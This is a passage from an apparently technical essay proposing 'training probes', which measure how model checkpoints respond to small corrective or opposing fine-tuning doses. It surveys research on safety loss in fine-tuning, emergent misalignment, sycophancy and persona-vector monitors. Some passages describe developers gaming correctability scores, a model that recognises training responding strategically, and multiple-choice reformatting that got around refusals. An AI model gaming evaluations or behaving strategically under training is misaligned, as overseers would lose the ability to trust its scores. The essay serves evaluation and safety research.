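Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for tying the dose to capability. They point out that results for SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, are hard to compare because the teams that developed them trained different layers with different settings, asked different harmful questions and used different judges. Practitioners usually choose settings by how well the model does the task, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues think safety researchers should do the same.

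They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights each, on five datasets. They used four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset, and tested each run after each of its five passes through the data. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check. The safety test used 1,840 prompts from four collections.

One of their results shows why capability matters, because a comparison on safety alone would have favored a model that had hardly learned its task. SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning to keep them closer to the changes that turned the base model into an aligned one. Ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the larger Llama model's accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%, and 6.9% of its answers to the safety prompts were then harmful. The safest SafeLoRA version gave 2.5% harmful answers, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. Another version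 reached 67.8% accuracy with 3.2% harmful answers.

The length of the training also affected the conclusion. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then improved, while accuracy tended to keep rising. The last copy was usually the most accurate, so a developer would be most likely to use it. A probe that stops after one pass could therefore make a model look more fragile than it would be in practice.

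Choosing each model's most accurate version still doesn't give every model the same gain. The table shows the results, as percentages, for ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 9.7 | 35.8 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 45.9 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
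| Qwen, 4 billion weights | 57.7 | 72.8 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, 8 billion weights | 44.4 | 76.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

The gains in accuracy range from 15 to 32 points. To limit every model to a 15-point gain, an evaluator would have to stop three of them early, possibly while their safety was at its worst. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed small formatting differences that could have made models look less capable than they were.

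### When the safety test stops working

Training can make a model better at its task while making the safety test meaningless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, which it learned to answer with one letter. The most accurate version got 86.9% of them right, but the judge rated 48.7% of its answers to the safety prompts as harmful, up from 27.0% before training. After training on true-or-false reading questions, that share fell to 5.2%.

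The judge often misread the short replies that such models gave to safety prompts, so its ratings don't show that training on science made the model dangerous or that training on reading made it safe. For example, when a prompt asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, a Llama model trained on the true-or-false questions replied "FALSE", and the judge marked this as unsafe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here GPT-2, and high values can indicate incoherent answers. Another option is to rewrite the safety questions in the format the model has learned, but this changes the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research in which turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions got around models' refusals. A sham dose in the same format might cancel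 some of the judge's errors, but it wouldn't make a one-letter answer informative.

The choice of test prompts mattered even when the training data called for longer answers. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model was much less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of risk, but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests chosen for being clearly harmful.

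The judges could also disagree. When the smallest Llama model was trained on everyday instructions, one judge rated fewer of its answers harmful after the fifth pass than after the first. Another judge, which checked only whether the model had complied, found that it complied more often. Both could be right, since a model can respond to a harmful request without giving harmful information.

### One score or several

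*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence against using a single score. The researchers downloaded 213 adapters that other people had trained, 121 for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 92 for a Gemma model with 12 billion. They gave each fine-tuned model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and compared its answers with those of the original model. A judge scored every answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

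In many categories, the fine-tuned models were riskier on average. For Qwen, the increase was relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. But both families became safer on average about copyright, and in some other categories the size or direction of the change differed between them. Adapters for the same model also varied so much that, in many categories, the standard deviation was larger than the average change.

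An overall average could hide this. There were 257 requests about cyberattacks and 110 about copyright, so a model that got 0.3 points worse on cyberattacks and 0.7 points better on copyright would appear unchanged. The average also depends on how many requests the evaluator happened to collect for each category. There were 327 requests about violence and 20 about political persuasion, so violence would count about 16 times as much.

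These adapters weren't trained with a standard dose, so the study can't show how differently the two models would respond to the same training. Judging by their names, some adapters were meant to teach refusal, and at least one came from research on insecure code. Some of the variation in the smallest categories is probably noise. The differences between categories are more convincing, because each adapter was the same for all 13 categories.

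Yoshida and colleagues hope that models can learn to describe such changes themselves, which would take less work than testing every category. Their method is not yet a good substitute for testing. For new adapters and new categories, it correctly identified whether Qwen had become safer, riskier or neither 56% of the time, compared with 48% for always guessing the most common answer in the training set. For Gemma, the figures were 52% and 51%.

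For now, evaluators would do better to report a score for each category. They may also need separate scores for other conditions, since Bakman and colleagues' fragile models failed after some updates but not others, and Kaplan's Qwen model looked much more resistant when it could reason. A developer choosing one checkpoint must still decide how much each score matters, preferably before seeing the results.

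### Ceiling effects

A model that starts near the top has little room to improve, and Huang and colleagues' formula suggests that improvement starts to slow well below the maximum. The formula includes the factor S(1 − S), where S is the aligned rate. This factor is 0.25 for a model at 50% and about 0.02 for one at 98%, so the same push would change the first model almost 13 times as fast.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by measuring the change in log-odds:

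log-odds = ln[S / (1 − S)].

For small changes, measuring gains in log-odds cancels the factor S(1 − S), leaving only the forces in the formula. But it can also reverse a ranking. If one model improves from 50% to 75% and another from 90% to 97%, the first gains more in percentage points (25 against 7), while the second gains more in log-odds (1.28 against 1.10). The results alone don't determine which scale is better.

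Log-odds also magnify tiny differences near the maximum score. If the number of misaligned answers falls from four to two out of 400, a model's log-odds rise by 0.70, which is more than half of what the other models gained. It's usually better to write harder prompts, on which the candidates start well below the maximum, or to compare only checkpoints that start at about the same level.

### Alignment or ease of training?

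A large response to a corrective dose may show only that a model is easy to train. A checkpoint that changes a lot with every step might learn flattery or British spelling as quickly as honesty. Frisby and Braden similarly suspected that Feuerstein's tests partly measured personality and motivation.

The sham dose can help test this. Suppose it teaches British spelling, and the evaluator tests the sham copies on spelling as well as alignment. Checkpoint P gains 20 points in honesty from the real dose and 60 points in spelling from the sham dose, while Q gains 15 and 20. P learned more honesty, but it also learned three times as much spelling, so its advantage may have nothing to do with alignment. With enough checkpoints, the evaluator could predict each one's honesty gain from its spelling gain and see which gained more than predicted, without any extra training runs.

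The evidence is mixed on whether ease of training explains the results. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues repeatedly misaligned and repaired became less responsive to both kinds of training, which fits that explanation. But in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, the larger Qwen model improved most at mathematics while its rate of harmful answers barely changed, so a model that learns a task quickly doesn't always become unsafe quickly.

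A developer who expects to make many corrections may still want a model that is easy to train. But if a high score means only that the model is easy to train, the developer might get the same benefit from another checkpoint by raising the learning rate or training longer.

### When developers aim for the score

If a response score starts to influence which models companies release or buy, developers will have a reason to raise the score itself. The easiest way to raise a correctability score is to start from a worse model. A developer could skip the last stage of alignment training and let the training in the test replace it. That model might go from 70% to 95% and score higher on correctability than one that goes from 94% to 97%, although the second is better both before and after the dose.

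Rescaling the weights, the only difference between the two tiny networks, can also change the response to a fixed dose. Language models contain pairs of matrices that allow similar changes, so in principle a developer could raise the response without changing how the model behaves before the dose.

Resistance scores have a different problem, because developers can train a model to withstand the particular dose. They can do this without intending to cheat. Hossain and colleagues' version of the Booster defence, for example, failed against attacks stronger than the one they had tuned it on. Repeatedly choosing the checkpoints that do best on one dose could have a similar effect, even if nobody trains on it. A model that recognizes that it is being trained might also respond strategically.

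If evaluators reported the post-dose level together with the response, they would expose a model that started from an artificially low level. They could also keep the data and settings secret and change them regularly, making some doses much stronger than the developer expects. But outsiders can't check or repeat a secret test, and if the dose changes every year, scores may not be comparable from one year to the next.

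## Does the response predict more than an ordinary score does?

Even a reliable response score with a clear meaning is worth the extra training only if it has incremental validity, meaning that it adds to what ordinary scores predict. Psychologists also check dynamic tests of children for incremental validity.

### Measuring what a score adds

The usual method is a regression in two steps. Suppose an evaluator tests a set of checkpoints before and after a small dose, and the developer later gives all of them the full training it has planned. Let X be a checkpoint's aligned rate at the start, Y its aligned rate after the small dose and F its aligned rate after the full training. The evaluator predicts F from X alone, then from X and Y together:

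step 1: F = a + bX

step 2: F = a + bX + cY,

estimating a and b afresh in the second step. R² is the share of the variation in F that a prediction explains, so

incremental validity = R² in step 2 − R² in step 1.

A score can predict well on its own and still add little to a prediction that already uses another score. If X and Y each correlate with F at r, and with each other at q, then R² is r² in step 1 and 2r²/(1 + q) in step 2. When r is 0.6 and q is 0.7, R² rises from 36% to 42%. The dose therefore adds only 6 percentage points, even though Y alone predicts F as well as X does. If q were 0.3, the dose would add 19 points.

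This method also avoids part of the argument over gain scores. Once X is in the regression, adding the gain Y − X explains exactly as much as adding Y, because the regression can adjust b to compensate. The choice between Y and Y − X matters only when the evaluator uses one of them alone.

### The record in schools

In 2008, Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of how well dynamic tests predict children's later achievement. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) reports that dynamic and static scores in that review correlated about equally well with later achievement, but that dynamic scores explained some variation in reading, writing, mathematics and reasoning that static scores did not. One would expect this from two tests that overlap without being identical.

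Dixon and colleagues then reviewed 18 studies of reading that all controlled for static test scores. The table shows how much of the variation in later reading the dynamic tests explained beyond those scores.

| Later reading skill | What the dynamic test taught | Added variation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words accurately | Hearing the sounds in words | 4–21% |
| Reading words accurately | Decoding unfamiliar words or symbols | 1–17% |
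| Reading fluently | Hearing the sounds in words | 1–9% |
| Reading fluently | Decoding unfamiliar words or symbols | 4–8% |
| Understanding a text | Word parts and grammar | 4–33.4% |
| Understanding a text | Decoding unfamiliar words | 1% |
| Reading made-up words | Invented names for cartoon animals | 6% |

The median addition was about 5%, and in several analyses it was too small to distinguish from chance. In one study, 275 children took a reading test and got a hint after each wrong answer. Their first answers predicted how their reading would develop, but their answers after the hint did not.

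The figures vary partly because the studies controlled for different things in step 1. The 33.4% comes from a study of 50 teenage girls in Iran who were learning English, which controlled only for a static test of the same skill. A study of 813 pupils in Chile controlled for earlier reading comprehension, and the dynamic test added 4–5%. This addition was no longer statistically significant once the researchers included a test of nonverbal reasoning. The 1% comes from a study of 318 children with one of the longest lists of controls, including vocabulary, IQ and attention.

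The precision of these estimates also depends on sample size. If a dynamic score truly explains 9% of the variation that a static score leaves unexplained, the estimate from a study of 50 pupils could easily fall anywhere from almost zero to nearly 30%. With 813 pupils, the range is roughly 6% to 13%.

Small samples also make useless predictors look useful. Adding a column of random numbers to the regression raises R² by an average of (1 − R² in step 1)/(n − 2), where n is the number of children or checkpoints. If the static score explains 40% of the variation among 10 checkpoints, random numbers will add 7.5 percentage points on average, which is more than the typical dynamic reading test added. An evaluator can avoid this by fitting the regression on some checkpoints and testing its predictions on the others.

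Timing and background also affect the results. Many children score close to zero on a static reading test before they have had any lessons, so the test can't distinguish between them. In one Danish study, a dynamic test in kindergarten added 7% to predictions of reading at the end of that year and 3% to predictions for the following November. It added nothing detectable to predictions for the end of first grade.

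A second review, *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?* (Dixon, Oxley and Nash, 2022), found that the benefit can last longer for some children. In an American study it covers, a kindergarten dynamic test's contribution to predicting reading disorder fell from 7% in second grade to 2% in fifth grade for white pupils, but rose from 5% to 14% for Hispanic pupils, most of whom were still learning English. Static tests were worse at identifying which Hispanic pupils would have trouble reading.

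If models are similar, a probe should add most to an ordinary score when the candidates come from developers who prepared them differently. Checkpoints from one training run have had nearly the same preparation, so the probe has less to correct for.

The second review also compared the tests by AUC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen child with a reading disorder as at higher risk than a randomly chosen child without one. Guessing gives 0.5. In one study of 90 kindergarten children, the AUC was 0.61 for a static test and 0.69 for a dynamic one. Across the studies, combining the two kinds of test generally worked best, though the improvement over the dynamic test alone was often slight.

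*Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* is the closest school parallel to a training probe. The study used a short dynamic test, in effect a small dose of teaching, to forecast how 134 first-grade pupils who were making too little progress in ordinary lessons would respond to 14 weeks of small-group tutoring.

### When a better score leads to a worse model

The best evidence on language models comes from training them on mathematics problems. Developers of reasoning models usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then train it with reinforcement learning, sometimes with a different team in charge of each stage. The fine-tuning team tries to hand over the model with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether that model is also the best after reinforcement learning.

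Kang and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a Mistral model with 12 billion and a Qwen model with 4 billion. In one set of experiments, they varied how many worked solutions a model trained on and how many times it went through them. In another, they kept the training the same and varied the solutions, choosing the shortest, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. All the versions of a model then had the same kind of reinforcement learning, in runs of up to five days. They repeated this stage at least four times for each version and reported the best result. They measured average accuracy on seven mathematics tests before and after the reinforcement learning. The whole project took over a million GPU hours.

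For the Llama model, the score after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in the final score (R² = 0.43). So the ordinary score was informative, but it left more than half of the variation unexplained, and sometimes it pointed the wrong way:

- The Mistral model scored higher after eight passes through the same solutions than after two, but ended up worse after reinforcement learning.
- Fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's score far above that of the base model, yet more passes lowered its final score.
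- Training on the shortest solutions improved scores fastest during fine-tuning, but the final results were worse than with randomly chosen solutions.

A developer who kept the last checkpoint by default could therefore have chosen badly here, even though that rule was hard to beat for models that got no further training.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors, neither of which requires any reinforcement learning. One is the loss on worked solutions held back from fine-tuning. As a model trained repeatedly on the same training solutions, its accuracy kept improving, but its held-out loss eventually rose, and models with a higher loss gained less from further training. Chang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they chose models to use without further training, where validation loss was the worst of the three rules. A measure can therefore predict how much a model will gain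 from further training even if it is a poor guide to the model's current performance.

The other predictor is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. An evaluator has the model write n answers to each problem, counts the c correct ones and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The result is then averaged over the problems. If one of four answers is correct, there are six ways to choose two of them, and three of those miss the correct one, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

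Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first has the better ordinary score, 50% against 40%. But its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, is still 50%, while the second model's is almost 100%. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own correct answers, so the second model can get rewards on every problem and the first on only half of them.

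To compare the predictors, Kang and colleagues fitted a line on half of the models and used it to predict the final scores of the other half. The table gives the average R² over 100 random splits, with the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores in parentheses.

| Models compared | Score after fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, different amounts of training | 0.57 (0.75) | 0.88 (0.94) | 0.87 (0.95) |
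| Mistral, different amounts of training | 0.29 (0.78) | 0.79 (0.90) | 0.57 (0.92) |
| Llama, different solutions | 0.58 (0.69) | – | 0.92 (0.94) |
| Mistral, different solutions | 0.73 (0.70) | – | 0.98 (0.98) |

Held-out loss is missing from the last two rows because there is no fair common set on which to compare models trained on different kinds of solutions. Some R² values are rough, with standard errors of up to 0.32, but pass@64 predicted better than the ordinary score in every row. Measuring pass@64 takes many more answers than an ordinary test (Kang and colleagues collected 256 per problem), but far less work than days of reinforcement learning.

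Kang and colleagues tested the predictors as substitutes for the ordinary score but didn't report what each adds to it. They also didn't test a short burst of reinforcement learning as a predictor. They do cite earlier work suggesting that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best, so the response to a small dose could be misleading.

Later work supports the main finding. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after identical reinforcement learning, models that start from stronger fine-tuned checkpoints can do significantly worse than models that start from weaker ones. *PriFT* (2026) finds that one fine-tuning method, DFT, produces a stronger checkpoint than standard fine-tuning, but that checkpoint gains less from reinforcement learning. However, a method can do well at both stages. The new method that *PriFT*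 proposes improved results after fine-tuning and gave the best overall results after reinforcement learning.

### What the model can already do

Pass@k works as a predictor because it detects abilities that a model rarely shows. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tries to describe these hidden abilities more fully, using two measurements taken before any reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is how often the model can produce a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, which Qu measures by pass@k with a large k. Primitive coverage is how well the model performs each separate skill the solution needs when a prompt tells it exactly what to do. Since one missing skill can ruin a solution, Qu scores coverage by the weakest:

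primitive coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ),

where q is the model's success rate on each of the m skills.

If both measurements are high, reinforcement learning only has to make the model produce its existing solutions more often. If the model has the skills but almost never combines them, it may first need examples of combining them. If it lacks a skill, it probably needs to be taught that skill.

Qu tested this on three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying both in that order turns 48215 into 82154 and then into 12154. The problems required sequences of two to four operations, and each model had 64 attempts at 150 new problems before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts before and after reinforcement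 learning, averaged over three training runs.

| Earlier training | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 mixed sequences | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, plus 300 mixed sequences | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| Moving digits only, plus 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

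The models in the first row could do each operation almost perfectly, but this didn't help either Qwen model, because neither ever solved a complete problem in the test. A hundred examples of mixed sequences were enough to change that. The models in the last row could rarely do the addition on its own, yet they sometimes used it correctly within a sequence, and they improved. Primitive coverage was therefore misleading in both directions, and Qu acknowledges the experiments don't show that it adds anything to full-solution support.

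Gemma's result in the first row is evidence both for and against using a training probe. All three models scored zero, even with 64 attempts per problem, and only training revealed that one of them, Gemma, could learn the task. But Qu later found in Gemma's logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. A larger static test on those training problems could have given some indication that Gemma would learn.

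Training histories can also help predict later learning, but perhaps only early in training. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, studied this in small networks that were not language models. In one experiment with up to 240 passes through the data, a network's history over the first 12 passes predicted its final error about 30% better than its current error did. After 48 passes, there was no clear difference between the two predictors. As with the dynamic reading tests, the extra information helped most before the ordinary score had become informative.

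In their main experiment, Hofmann and Mäder trained copies of each network for 100 steps on a new task and measured how much the loss fell. Rescaling some of the weights changed this response in 11 of 12 networks at the strongest setting, even though it left every answer the same. They then tried to predict the response from 748 measurements of the network's current state, including its weights, activations and gradients. The typical error was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the responses used to fit the predictor, and adding the training history didn't help. These measurements could not replace the training run in this case, although the test included only six networks.

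### Forecasting changes in alignment

There is fairly good evidence that a model's current alignment score can fail to predict how later training will change it. Huang and colleagues found that checkpoints with the same alignment score could still respond differently to later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models that had read different material about AI during pretraining. Some started out much less misaligned than others, but after harmful fine-tuning all four were misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers.

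It is less clear what would predict the change better. Model size helps a little, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of emergent misalignment across 12 open models. But checkpoints from the same run are all the same size, so size can't predict differences between them.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the change from the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 faults, such as flattery and deception, with multiple-choice questions. An AI model read the data and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. Their forecaster combined these ratings with how often the fault had appeared in other training runs and how often the model being fine-tuned had chosen the misaligned answers before training. It reached an AUC of 0.80 on the five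 strongest models, which the researchers had left out when fitting it.

The model's starting score only weakly predicted the outcome, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. This is evidence against using static alignment tests as forecasts, but it may also be evidence against using training probes. If the data mostly determine the outcome, different models will tend to respond similarly to the same dose, and small differences between models are hard to measure reliably.

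Other researchers examine the model's activations. A persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice, so a shift along it during training may indicate a change in character. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use seven directions, for traits including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. They find each one by comparing the model's activations under instructions that express the trait with its activations under instructions that contradict it. They then track how the model moves along all seven as it trains on new data, and use the pattern to estimate how often it gives misaligned answers.

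They tested this on 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

| Method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe ones | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

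These results are impressive, but they mostly concern detection rather than prediction. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the seven-trait monitor flagged four before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The monitor also has to observe the training itself, so it could reduce the resources needed for the test at the end of a probe but couldn't replace the dose. It also needs calibrating. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a larger Qwen model without refitting, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

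Some measurements taken before training do predict alignment afterwards, but they predict differences between questions rather than between models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations as it read each test question before harmful fine-tuning. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how aligned the model's answers were after fine-tuning. A developer could use this to decide which questions to ask after training, but it doesn't help much in choosing a checkpoint.

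*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closest to showing that a small alignment dose predicts the effect of a larger one. Nadaf calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning would push a 14-billion-parameter model toward misaligned answers on each of 75 groups of prompts. The calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model had actually moved on each group after up to 375 steps.

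However, the forecast mostly reflected how easily the answers to each prompt shift, whatever the training. The model moved toward misaligned answers even when the insecure code in its training data came with an educational explanation. When the trained models wrote their own answers, those trained on plain insecure code weren't misaligned more often than those trained on code with the explanation.

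No published study appears to have given several models or checkpoints a small alignment dose and tested whether their responses predict the effect of a larger one. The evidence from mathematics is much stronger, because Kang and colleagues compared many versions of the same models and then gave them the full training. An alignment study would also need better static predictors in step 1 than a single aligned rate. One candidate is an equivalent of pass@k, which would measure how often a model gives at least one aligned answer in many attempts at a question it usually gets wrong.

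The study would have to be large unless the probe is very informative. Suppose the static scores explain 40% of the variation in the final aligned rate. If the small dose explains another 5 percentage points, as in the typical reading study, the study would need about 90 checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting the addition. If it explains another 20 points, about 20 checkpoints would be enough.

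## A training probe worked through beside ordinary checkpoint selection

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a good first behaviour for a training probe to measure. It is common, an evaluator can check it against known facts, and a copy of the model that has become more sycophantic about trivia isn't dangerous. It also responds to short training, though the effect varies by model. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO on trivia questions and reduced sycophancy by 93% in a Mistral model but by only 46% in a smaller Gemma model.

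The obvious fix, teaching the model to stand by its answers, can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish caving in, when a model drops a correct answer just because the user objects, from updating, when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. They trained a Llama model only to withstand pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, it then caved in 33 points less often, but it also corrected itself 54 points less often when given a reference note. An evaluator who tested only for caving in would have counted this as a success. Training the same model on both skills improved both on three of four datasets, so the probe below teaches and tests both.

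### The doses

Suppose the candidates are three checkpoints, A, B and C, from one training run. The training data are 640 pairs of replies to questions from TriviaQA, a published trivia collection. In half of the pairs, the user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason, and the better reply keeps the answer. In the other half, the user responds to a wrong answer with a passage that contains the right one, and the better reply accepts the correction.

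All three doses use these same pairs:

- **Corrective dose:** the better reply is the preferred one in every pair.
- **Opposing dose:** the worse reply is the preferred one in every pair, which teaches the model to cave in and to ignore evidence.
- **Sham dose:** the worse reply is the preferred one in a random half of the pairs, so there is no consistent lesson. Pandey used a sham with shuffled preferences too.

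Because the text is identical, the doses can't differ in length, subject or how new the material is to the model.

The evaluator also has to decide which model writes the replies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that seemingly neutral preference data can pass on sycophancy, and recommends taking the preferred and rejected replies from models about equally sycophantic. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) warns that replies from an older, weaker model can make the trained model less capable. Ma and colleagues built the pairs from each model's own answers, but using them here would give every checkpoint a different dose. A reasonable compromise is to have the training run's starting model write all the replies.

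The dose has to be large enough to show whether a checkpoint learns good behaviour more easily than bad. If each checkpoint serves as its own reference, the corrective and opposing doses push its weights in exactly opposite directions at the first step. After a tiny dose, a checkpoint's gain from the corrective dose would be almost the same size as its loss from the opposing one, so the most correctable checkpoint would always look the least resistant.

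The table gives the remaining settings.

| Part of the probe | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Method | DPO with β = 0.1, each checkpoint as its own reference | Every pair starts with the same weight |
| Adapter | LoRA of rank 16 with a scaling setting (alpha) of 64, on all linear layers | Kaplan used these settings, and they avoid guessing which layers matter |
| Learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵, held constant | Copies saved at steps 10 and 20 can serve as smaller doses |
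| Length | 40 steps of 16 pairs | The model sees each pair once |
| Seeds | The same five for every checkpoint and dose | Using the same order of examples may cancel some of the noise |
| Server | One server for all tests | Kaplan's results for an unchanged model differed by up to 3 points between servers |

Kaplan used this learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, so it may not suit DPO. The evaluator should first try all three doses on a fourth checkpoint that isn't a candidate, and adjust the learning rate if the scores hardly move or the copies break down.

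This trial could also reveal a corrective dose that makes a model worse. Ma and colleagues' Qwen model caved in to pressure only 17% of the time before training, and training it to resist made it cave in more often on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. A dose that corrects a very sycophantic model may be wrong for one that already resists pressure fairly well.

The evaluator deletes the probe-trained adapters after the tests, and the developer continues with the original checkpoint. The developer should keep the probe's questions out of later training, or the next probe will test material the model was already trained on.

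### The tests

The evaluator tests each copy on 800 items, 600 in chat and 200 as an agent. The chat items come from collections that the doses didn't use. For half of these items, the evaluator takes questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and has the user object to a correct answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* also trained on other question sets and tested on MMLU with the user's suggested answers added.

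The other 300 items test updating, using questions from the PopQA dataset about lesser-known people and things. The user supplies the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article, presented as a reference note in half of the conversations and as the user's own claim in the rest. The wording matters because all four models that Ma and colleagues tested were less likely to correct themselves when the same text was presented as the user's opinion.

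The evaluator writes the assistant's first answer into every conversation. If each copy gave its own first answer, a copy that had forgotten some facts would face different test items from the others. The items on pressure use questions that all three checkpoints get right when simply asked, and the items on evidence use questions that all three get wrong.

In the agent tasks, the model works with simulated tools. For example, the conversation might show that it has repaired a spreadsheet formula and checked the result. In one version, the user wrongly insists that the formula is still broken, and the aligned action is to leave the formula unchanged and explain why. In another, a tool reports a real error, and the aligned action is to fix it. These tasks are necessary because a correction can work in chat but fail when the model takes actions. Kaplan's preliminary run also used agent tasks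 with scripted tools, but the main experiments used only chat.

A program can score the multiple-choice answers, and an AI judge scores the rest without knowing which copy wrote them. If the model can reason before answering, the evaluator runs every test with reasoning on and off. Fine-tuning can make a reasoning model reach its token limit before it answers. This happened at least once on 30% of Kaplan's questions after training on correct medical advice, and almost never before training. The evaluator should fix the limit in advance and report how many items have no answer.

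The coherence check has two parts. First, the judge marks any answer that makes no sense. These answers count as not aligned but also appear in a separate total, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed how easily broken answers can be mistaken for unsafe ones. Second, each copy answers 200 plain factual questions, since the training could damage its knowledge. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, training a Gemma model to withstand pressure lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 8.5 points. If more than 5% of any copy's answers make no sense, the evaluator halves the learning rate for all the checkpoints and starts again, because changing it for only one would give that checkpoint a different dose.

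### The scoring and decision rules

The evaluator calculates the aligned rate over all 800 items, averages it over the five seeds, and then subtracts the sham result. They also report separate scores for chat, agent tasks, pressure and evidence.

Before running anything, the developer chooses between resistance and correctability, and picks a scale for measuring it. The decision rule could then be:

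1. Start with the checkpoint that has the highest static score.
2. Consider only other checkpoints that score within 2 points of it.
3. Switch to one of those only if its chosen response is at least 3 points better, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, and it does no worse in either chat or agent tasks.

This rule favours the static winner because the static score measures the model people will use first. The limits of 2 and 3 points are judgements, and a developer who worries more about later training could allow a larger static gap. Setting the limits in advance prevents the developer from trying several rules and keeping the one that selects the checkpoint they already preferred.

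### Three checkpoints

The table gives invented results for the three checkpoints. The aligned rates are percentages, and the responses compare each dose with the sham.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static aligned rate | 92 | 91 | 88 |
| After the sham dose | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| After the corrective dose | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| After the opposing dose | 80 | 86 | 74 |
| Response to correction, in points | +3 | +6 | +7 |
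| Response to correction, in log-odds | +0.44 | +0.98 | +0.85 |
| Response to opposition, in points | −11 | −4 | −13 |
| Response to opposition, in log-odds | −0.93 | −0.38 | −0.85 |

Static selection picks A. Resistance picks B, which loses only 4 points to the opposing dose. Correctability picks C in percentage points but B in log-odds:

B: ln(96/4) − ln(90/10) = 3.18 − 2.20 = 0.98

C: ln(94/6) − ln(87/13) = 2.75 − 1.90 = 0.85.

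The corrective dose fixed 7 of C's 13 mistakes per 100 answers and 6 of B's 10. C therefore improved more in percentage points, but B improved more in log-odds. Percentage points count the mistakes fixed, while log-odds near the top of the range depend mostly on the proportion fixed, which is 54% for C and 60% for B. The ranking for resistance also depends on the scale. B is the most resistant on both, but A comes second in percentage points and C comes second in log-odds.

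The better scale depends on the developer's purpose. Points directly measure how many bad answers this correction will prevent. The proportion may be a better guide to how the checkpoints would respond to correction of some other fault, where they might start from quite different levels. A developer who only wants the best model after correction doesn't need either scale, because B reaches 96% and the others reach 94%. B also has the highest level after the opposing dose.

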